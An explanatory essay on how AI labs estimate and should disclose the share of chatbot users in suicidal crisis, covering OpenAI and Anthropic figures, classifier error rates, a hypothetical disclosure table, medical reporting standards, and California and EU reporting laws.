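| Anthropic, disempowerment, January 2026 | About 0.33% with severe vulnerability | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Claude Opus 4.5 | Over 95% within one severity level of human labels | Conversation |

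Severe vulnerability, the category behind the one in 300 figure, is wider than the category behind the 0.15% figure. It includes acute crises and imminent safety concerns, but also people whose judgement is severely compromised by a combination of problems such as bereavement and medical emergencies, many of whom have no thoughts of suicide. So although one in 300 is more than twice 0.15%, we can't conclude that Claude's users are twice as likely to be in crisis.

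The figures also use different units. If every Claude user had ten conversations a week, 0.33% of conversations could come from anywhere between 0.33% and 3.3% of users. The rate also depends on what people use the service for, so a company could lower its rate by attracting more programmers. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development. If none of those showed severe vulnerability, the rate among the rest would be about 0.56%.

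The validation in the disempowerment study is weak evidence that this figure is accurate, because it counts a label as agreeing with the human rating if the two are within one level on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe). A program that labelled every conversation "mild" would agree with people on more than 99% of ordinary traffic without finding a single severe case. Claude Opus 4.5 surely does much better. But suppose 0.2% of conversations are truly severe and 2% are moderate, and the model labels the severe ones correctly but also labels 5% of the moderate ones as severe. Every one of those errors is within one level of the human rating, but the measured rate is 0.3% instead of 0.2%.

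The study also includes a conversion like those in the press. It applies its rates to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and estimates that 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorting reality and 300,000 would involve severe vulnerability. This shows that low rates can involve many people. But the rates come from Claude, which people use unusually heavily for programming, and they could be quite different on a chatbot used mostly for companionship or homework.

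To compare companies fairly, one group of labellers would need to apply one definition to random samples of users from each service, and the rates would need to be adjusted for age, country and type of use. Even then, a higher rate wouldn't necessarily mean a worse product, since people may confide in a chatbot because it responds well. Ranking companies by rate could also tempt them to adopt narrow definitions. The chatbots' replies are easier to compare fairly, because testers can send the same simulated users to every model, as Transluce did.

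### The criticism, and the case for publishing anyway

Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021 and has since left, responded to the October figures in a *New York Times* essay. Tangermann quotes him in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users* as calling the release a "great first step" but objecting that it came "without comparison to rates from the past few months". Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health issues and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler wanted evidence that the issues had been mitigated, which a single week's rate can't provide.

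According to DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reprint of the essay, Adler proposed regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other safety data. Platformer more modestly hoped for updated figures within six months or a year. Neither the regular reports nor the updated figures appeared on those schedules.

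Adler is right that the missing history matters, but old figures from an earlier classifier would lead to the false comparisons described above. OpenAI would need to apply the October 2025 method to samples from earlier months, where the conversations still exist. A fall in the number of users in crisis would not by itself show that Altman was right, because his claim was about how the product affects people.

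Adler has also argued that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes this point and observes that OpenAI put the 65–80% fall in bad replies in its post's subtitle. Selective publication weakens a figure even when every number is accurate. If a lab tried three reasonable definitions, got 0.15%, 0.3% and 0.6%, and published only the first, readers could not know about the other two. The objection seems stronger for the fall in bad replies than for the 0.15%, because a company concerned only with its image would have avoided the week of alarming headlines that the 0.15% produced. Committing to publish on fixed dates, with the definition chosen in advance, would answer much of the objection to both figures.

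The companies defend early figures as useful despite their flaws. OpenAI called its numbers its "current best estimates" and argued that such measurements remain an important way to track its direction and progress, even if later ones aren't directly comparable. That is hard to accept for small changes, because a new classifier can easily move the rate. Anthropic made a more modest argument, presenting its study of affective use as early evidence for a public discussion about how AI can support people's well-being.

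A rough estimate is worth publishing because many decisions need only a rough size. Before October 2025, outsiders relied on lawsuits and news stories, which can't show whether a problem affects a few hundred people or a million. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three is much better than none for a crisis line that wants to know whether referrals from chatbots could overwhelm it. The same estimate can't support a claim that a new model has reduced suicidal conversations by 10%.

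## What a lab should publish with the figure

Readers need to know how a lab produced an estimate to judge which decisions it supports. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, notes that outside evaluators must take usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic "at face value". With about a page of extra numbers, evaluators could redo the arithmetic and see which assumptions matter.

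### A minimum disclosure

The table lists what a lab should publish, with example entries for an invented lab that has 50 million weekly users and counts explicit suicidal planning or intent.

| Item | Hypothetical lab |
|---|---|
| Definition | In at least one message that week, the user states an intention to kill themselves, describes a plan or preparations, or reports an attempt in the previous seven days. Full rules online. |
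| Examples | Counted: "I'm going to kill myself on Saturday." Not counted: "Write a scene where Anna plans her suicide." |
| Unit and denominator | User-week. 50 million accounts that sent a message, including minors and business accounts but not logged-out use. |
| Dates | 7–13 September 2026. Labelling finished on 27 November. |
| Sampling design | Separate random samples of flagged and unflagged user-weeks, shuffled together. Users had deleted the text of 5% of the flagged selections and 1% of the unflagged ones. |
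| Labels above the threshold | 2,000 of 100,000 flagged user-weeks, with 900 episodes |
| Labels below the threshold | 40,000 of 49.9 million unflagged user-weeks, with 12 episodes |
| Reference standard | Trained labellers read the user's whole week without seeing the flags. A clinician settled disagreements. |
| Agreement | In the flagged sample, two labellers agreed on 840 positives and 1,020 negatives and disagreed on 140. Labellers recognised 46 of 50 inserted test cases. |
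| Sensitivity (r) | 75% (95% interval 63–85%) |
| False positive rate (f) | 0.11% (0.106–0.114%) |
| Raw estimate | 0.20% of user-weeks flagged |
| Corrected estimate | 0.12% (0.10–0.14%) |
| Version history | Classifier 7 replaced classifier 6 in August. Over 10–16 August, version 6 flagged 0.17% and version 7 flagged 0.20%. |

A reader can check the corrected estimate. Labellers confirmed 45% of the flags they read, so the 100,000 flags represent about 45,000 episodes. Each labelled unflagged user-week represents about 1,250 unflagged user-weeks, so the 12 episodes found among them represent about 15,000. The total is about 60,000 episodes in 50 million user-weeks, or 0.12%.

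Most of the uncertainty comes from those 12 episodes, which are compatible with about 8,000 to 26,000 missed episodes. A sceptical reader can also recalculate the estimate under other assumptions. If three of the 12 were fiction that the labellers mistook for real episodes, the estimate would fall to 0.11%. If labellers miss 8% of real episodes, as they did with the inserted test cases, it would rise to about 0.13%. The published interval doesn't account for either kind of labelling error.

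The version history shows that the change of classifier alone raised the raw figure by about 18%.

With these numbers, the lab could defend this sentence in public:

> Between 7 and 13 September 2026, users of about 0.12% of active accounts (95% sampling interval 0.10–0.14%), or roughly 60,000 of 50 million, wrote that they intended or planned to kill themselves, or had attempted to in the previous seven days. This estimate is based on random samples of conversations read by trained labellers.

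The sentence covers only what people wrote. The lab has no evidence for the different claim that "60,000 users are suicidal," although a press officer would probably prefer a sentence that short.

Labelling 42,000 user-weeks at five minutes each would take one person almost two years, not counting any second readings. A smaller lab could label fewer and publish a wider interval.

### Reporting standards from medicine

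Most of these items come from two checklists that medical researchers use. STARD, last revised in 2015, has 30 items for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Researchers who follow it report how they selected participants, what cut-off they used, and whether the people applying the reference standard knew the test result. They also report a cross-tabulation of test results against the reference standard and intervals for the accuracy estimates.

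GATHER, published in 2016, lists 18 items to report with estimates of population health, such as the number of people with a disease in each country. Researchers have to define the indicator, the population and the period, describe their data and any adjustments, and say which sources of uncertainty the interval includes. If they update earlier estimates, they also have to explain why the numbers changed.

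A lab reporting a crisis count needs both checklists because it first measures how accurate a classifier is, which STARD covers, and then uses it to estimate a rate in a population, which GATHER covers. GATHER also includes an item on how readers can obtain the analysis code. A lab might reasonably keep its classifier private, but the code that turns label counts into a percentage and an interval reveals nothing sensitive.

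Neither checklist guarantees a good estimate. A lab could fill in every row of the table and still have a poor definition or careless labellers, but a reader would be much more likely to notice these problems.

### What social media platforms publish

Social media companies have published similar rates for years. Meta defines prevalence as the share of content views that go to posts breaking a particular rule, and estimates it by having reviewers label a sample of views. For some rare violations, including suicide and self-injury content, Meta has published only an upper limit, such as 0.05% of views. A chatbot lab with few labels could also publish an upper limit. If it read 6,000 random user-weeks and found no episodes, it could report that the rate was probably no higher than 0.05%.

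YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. When YouTube introduced the metric in April 2021, it gave a range of 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020. This rate can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users, because it measures views rather than people. But it is about as low, so a low rate doesn't justify leaving out an interval.

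Both companies also paid for or invited outside reviews, which checked different things:

- In 2019, a group of academics convened through Yale Law School assessed whether Facebook's metrics and its way of calculating them were reasonable. They broadly approved of the prevalence metric but asked the company to publish accuracy rates for its human and automated decisions, and figures on how often reviewers agree.
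- In 2022, the accounting firm EY reported on Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021. It examined whether Meta had calculated them according to its stated criteria and whether its internal controls worked, and concluded that the figures were fairly stated.
- The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett assessed the statistical method behind YouTube's rate.

These reviews are useful, but a company can follow its stated method exactly and still get a misleading number if the labels are poor. For a crisis count, the most valuable review would have independent clinicians reread a random part of the labelled sample. The 2019 group's request is also the most relevant to chatbots, because OpenAI left out reviewer agreement and error rates in October 2025.

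### California's count of crisis referrals

California is the first place where chatbot companies will have to report a number related to suicide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. An operator must have a protocol that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm.

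The definition doesn't depend on how a company markets its product. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. In its legislative analysis *AB 1988* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of general-purpose models that can be companion chatbots.

From 1 July 2027, each operator must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must include the number of crisis referral notifications the operator issued in the previous calendar year, its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, and its protocols for preventing chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions. The office will post data from the reports online. The first reports will cover 2026, and no operator has had to file one yet.

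According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), the July 2025 draft of the bill required operators to report how many times they had detected suicidal ideation and how many times the chatbot had raised the subject itself. It also required regular third-party audits with a public summary. The final law contains none of these requirements. It limits the report to three listed items, which don't include the number of active users. An operator might be able to include its classifier's error rates when describing its detection protocol, but the law doesn't explicitly require this.

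The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define the phrase. To show that its method is evidence-based, a company would probably have to measure the method's sensitivity and false positives.

#### Why referrals are not a prevalence

A referral count depends on how the product works as well as on how many people are in crisis. Two companies with the same number of users and the same number of episodes in a year could have different referral counts if they design their notifications differently.

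| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| User-weeks with an episode | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of episodes the classifier catches | 50% | 90% |
| Notifications per caught episode | 1 | 4 |
| Notifications to wrongly flagged users | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Notifications reported to the state | 15,000 | 112,000 |

Company B reports more than seven times as many notifications as Company A, although its users are in crisis no more often. It is probably the safer product, since it misses 2,000 episodes and Company A misses 10,000. A journalist who ranked the companies by their reports could easily conclude that Company A is safer.

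Dividing by the number of users wouldn't fix this, because the count includes repeated notifications and false alarms and omits missed episodes. The law's trigger also covers ideation and self-harm, not just explicit planning. The law doesn't specify whether a company should count notifications worldwide or only those shown to Californians, and this choice could change the total by a large factor.

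If a company keeps its design and classifier fixed, a sudden rise in the count might still be an early sign that something has changed, and a crisis line could use the total to estimate how many calls to expect. But a second law makes a fixed design unlikely over the next two years.

#### Adam's Law and its audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces the earlier protections for minors with much more detailed ones, but it leaves the referral duty in place and doesn't amend the section on annual reports. From July 2027, operators that allow children must have a crisis protocol for them. If an operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to themselves, it must notify a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line. These new rules may lead companies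 to show more referrals, which could raise the 2027 count from July onward.

Adam's Law also brings back independent audits, due by January 2029 for existing chatbots and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Auditors must describe the operator's policies and practices, including its tests of whether its safeguards worked. The operator must publish only a high-level summary, and any full report that the Attorney General obtains is confidential. An auditor could ask for a classifier's error rates as evidence about the safeguards, but the law doesn't require anyone to estimate or publish the prevalence of crisis episodes.

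Other American laws require less or are still proposals. AB 1988, as introduced in April 2026, proposed an annual report on "crisis interruption pauses", in which a chatbot stops replying until a human has reviewed the conversation. This report would also count a company's responses rather than its users' crises. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, notes that New York's law on AI companions lacks California's reporting requirements.

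### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring the numbers in the table. Under Article 15, online intermediaries must publish, at least once a year, indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools they use for content moderation. Small companies are generally exempt. The largest platforms and search engines must report twice a year and break the accuracy indicators down by language.

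This probably does not cover a crisis classifier in a chatbot, for two reasons. First, the Act applies to services that transmit, store or search for information from other people, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies. The Act could most easily apply through a chatbot's search feature. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the 45 million at which the European Commission can designate a very large search engine. Second, even if the Act covers the search feature, a private conversation about suicide has little to do with search.

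The second reason applies even if the whole chatbot is covered. The Act defines content moderation as action against content that is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. A message telling a chatbot that the user plans to kill themselves usually does neither, so a classifier that responds by offering a helpline may not count as content moderation. A classifier that leads to account bans would fit the definition better.

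The Act also gives companies some freedom in how they measure errors. A company might report the share of automated removals that it reversed on appeal. That share gives some information about precision but doesn't measure what the system missed, because these appeals only concern content that was removed. A lab that wanted to follow the spirit of the rule would publish r and f, as in the table, separately for each major language.

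### What outsiders have been able to check

Two projects in 2026 gave outsiders unusual access to information about real conversations. They show what access companies are willing to give, though neither was designed to verify a prevalence figure.

The first was Transluce's evaluation of how chatbots respond to simulated users in crisis. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, not the conversations. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users more realistic and released MHUsage, a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with the versions that developers use.

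Transluce published a template of the legal agreements it signed and a disclosure of how the arrangements might affect its independence. This is a good model for other evaluators. But because the companies did the scanning, MHUsage can't show what their scans missed. If ChatGPT users refer to suicide in a code that OpenAI's system doesn't recognise, Transluce couldn't find out.

The second project, described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), was a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Claude answered the questions for every conversation, using the tool formerly called Clio, and the researchers received categories, descriptions and totals but never saw the conversations. The topics were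 collaboration with AI, users' feelings and productivity, so none of the groups tried to count crises.

Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and details that might help people break its rules. The researchers were otherwise free to publish unflattering findings, which is an improvement on a company's own analysis. But nobody could read the conversations, so mistakes caused by a badly worded question were hard to catch, and this matters a lot for rare events. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data.

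Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in each conversation and provides no way to answer "none", Claude will name one even when there is none. It adds that descriptions of groups of conversations tend to sound worse than the typical conversation in them. Anthropic warns against using these groups to make strong claims about how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

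Fixed categories would help, but they wouldn't be enough for a crisis count, because researchers who receive only totals can't tell how many cases are false positives. The pilot also sampled conversations instead of following users, so it couldn't have produced a share of users.

The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the effects of technology, would like companies to build a shared query system like Sentinel, which the US Food and Drug Administration uses to monitor drug safety. In Sentinel, researchers send questions to the hospitals and insurers that hold the records and get back only the answers. A similar system for AI companies would make it much easier to ask them all the same question, but it would have the same weakness as Anthropic's pilot unless someone also checked the labels against the text.

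#### A check that would test the figure

A few independent clinicians could test the hypothetical lab's 0.12% by rereading 500 randomly chosen user-weeks from the flagged sample and all 12 episodes from the unflagged one at the lab's offices. Adam's Law describes suitable precautions for auditors, such as reading on the premises and limits on copying and note-taking. The clinicians would publish only how often they agreed with the lab.

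This would be good evidence about false positives in the lab's labels, but weaker evidence about missed episodes. Even if the labellers had overlooked as many episodes in the unflagged sample as they found, rereading 4,000 of those 40,000 user-weeks would turn up only about one missed episode. The clinicians could check for missed episodes more efficiently by writing their own test cases and having the lab mix them into the next round of labelling.

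### Objections to fuller disclosure

**Privacy.** The disclosure table doesn't identify anyone, but finer breakdowns could. If a lab reported one episode among 40 teenage users in a small town, neighbours might guess who it was. Hiding the small number may not help if readers can work it out by subtracting the other categories from the total. The usual remedy is to report only large groups.

A table of totals gives anyone trying to identify users much less to work with than the results Anthropic's researchers have released, which included written descriptions of what groups of users did. Before releasing those results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed.

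The more serious intrusion happens earlier, when labellers read the conversations. Someone who thinks no employee should ever read them has a real objection to the estimate itself, and publishing the error rates doesn't answer it. But a company that publishes a percentage without having anyone read conversations asks the public to trust a number it hasn't checked, and it should at least say that the number is unchecked.

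Detailed disclosure can help people avoid detection, which is a good reason for secrecy about classifiers for fraud or child abuse material. Most people in crisis aren't trying to defeat a classifier, but some are, such as a teenager who doesn't want a parent to receive an alert. A lab should therefore keep its prompts, word lists and exact threshold private. It can still publish the share of episodes it catches, because knowing that this is 75% doesn't tell the teenager which words to avoid. Anthropic's pilot took a similar approach. It shared most findings about misuse but withheld those that described how users had got around its safeguards. The withholding affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study.

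Publishing examples is harder, because someone could use a list of borderline messages that the lab doesn't count to learn how to word a message to avoid an alert. The lab could mostly solve this by using one classifier for alerts and another for counting, since the published rules would then describe only the count.

A company might reasonably fear that publishing more numbers will lead to more misleading headlines. OpenAI's October 2025 figures were widely misread despite their caveats. But OpenAI published no head count, and journalists calculated their own. A lab that publishes a head count, with an interval and a sentence explaining what it covers, gives reporters something accurate to copy. Some will still write that 60,000 users are suicidal, but the lab can point to a published sentence that contradicts them.

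Readers may treat a long table as proof of accuracy. The lab can reduce this risk by putting the weakest number near the top. In the example, that number is the 12 episodes on which a quarter of the estimate is based.

**A penalty for the lab that looks hardest.** I find no easy answer to this one in any of the precedents.

 

A lab with a more sensitive classifier flags more episodes, so its raw figure looks worse. Suppose 0.12% of users are in crisis at each of two labs, and neither classifier raises false alarms. The lab whose classifier catches 90% of episodes reports 0.11%, while the lab whose classifier catches 30% reports 0.04%. Correcting for missed episodes would remove the difference if both labs measured what they missed, but if only one did, it would publish the higher figure.

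Publishing the classifier's sensitivity may also create evidence for lawsuits. A company that reports a sensitivity of 75% has admitted that its system misses a quarter of episodes, and a grieving family's lawyer could quote that in court. Courts may not favor a company that never measured sensitivity, but a cautious legal department could still advise against measuring it, so that there is no number to disclose.

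The Center for Humane Technology notes that some companies may also hesitate to support outside research if their rivals don't. A voluntary standard therefore relies on the most careful company to publish first and face the criticism alone, as OpenAI did to some extent in October 2025.

A common legal requirement would work better, because every company would have to publish its misses at the same time. But under California's current law, the state will post referral counts from 2027 without the number of users or any error rates, so the company that offers help most readily may appear to have the most dangerous product. The legislature could fix much of this by removing the sentence that limits the reports to three items and requiring companies to report the number of active users, the share of referrals that were correct and an estimate of the episodes missed.
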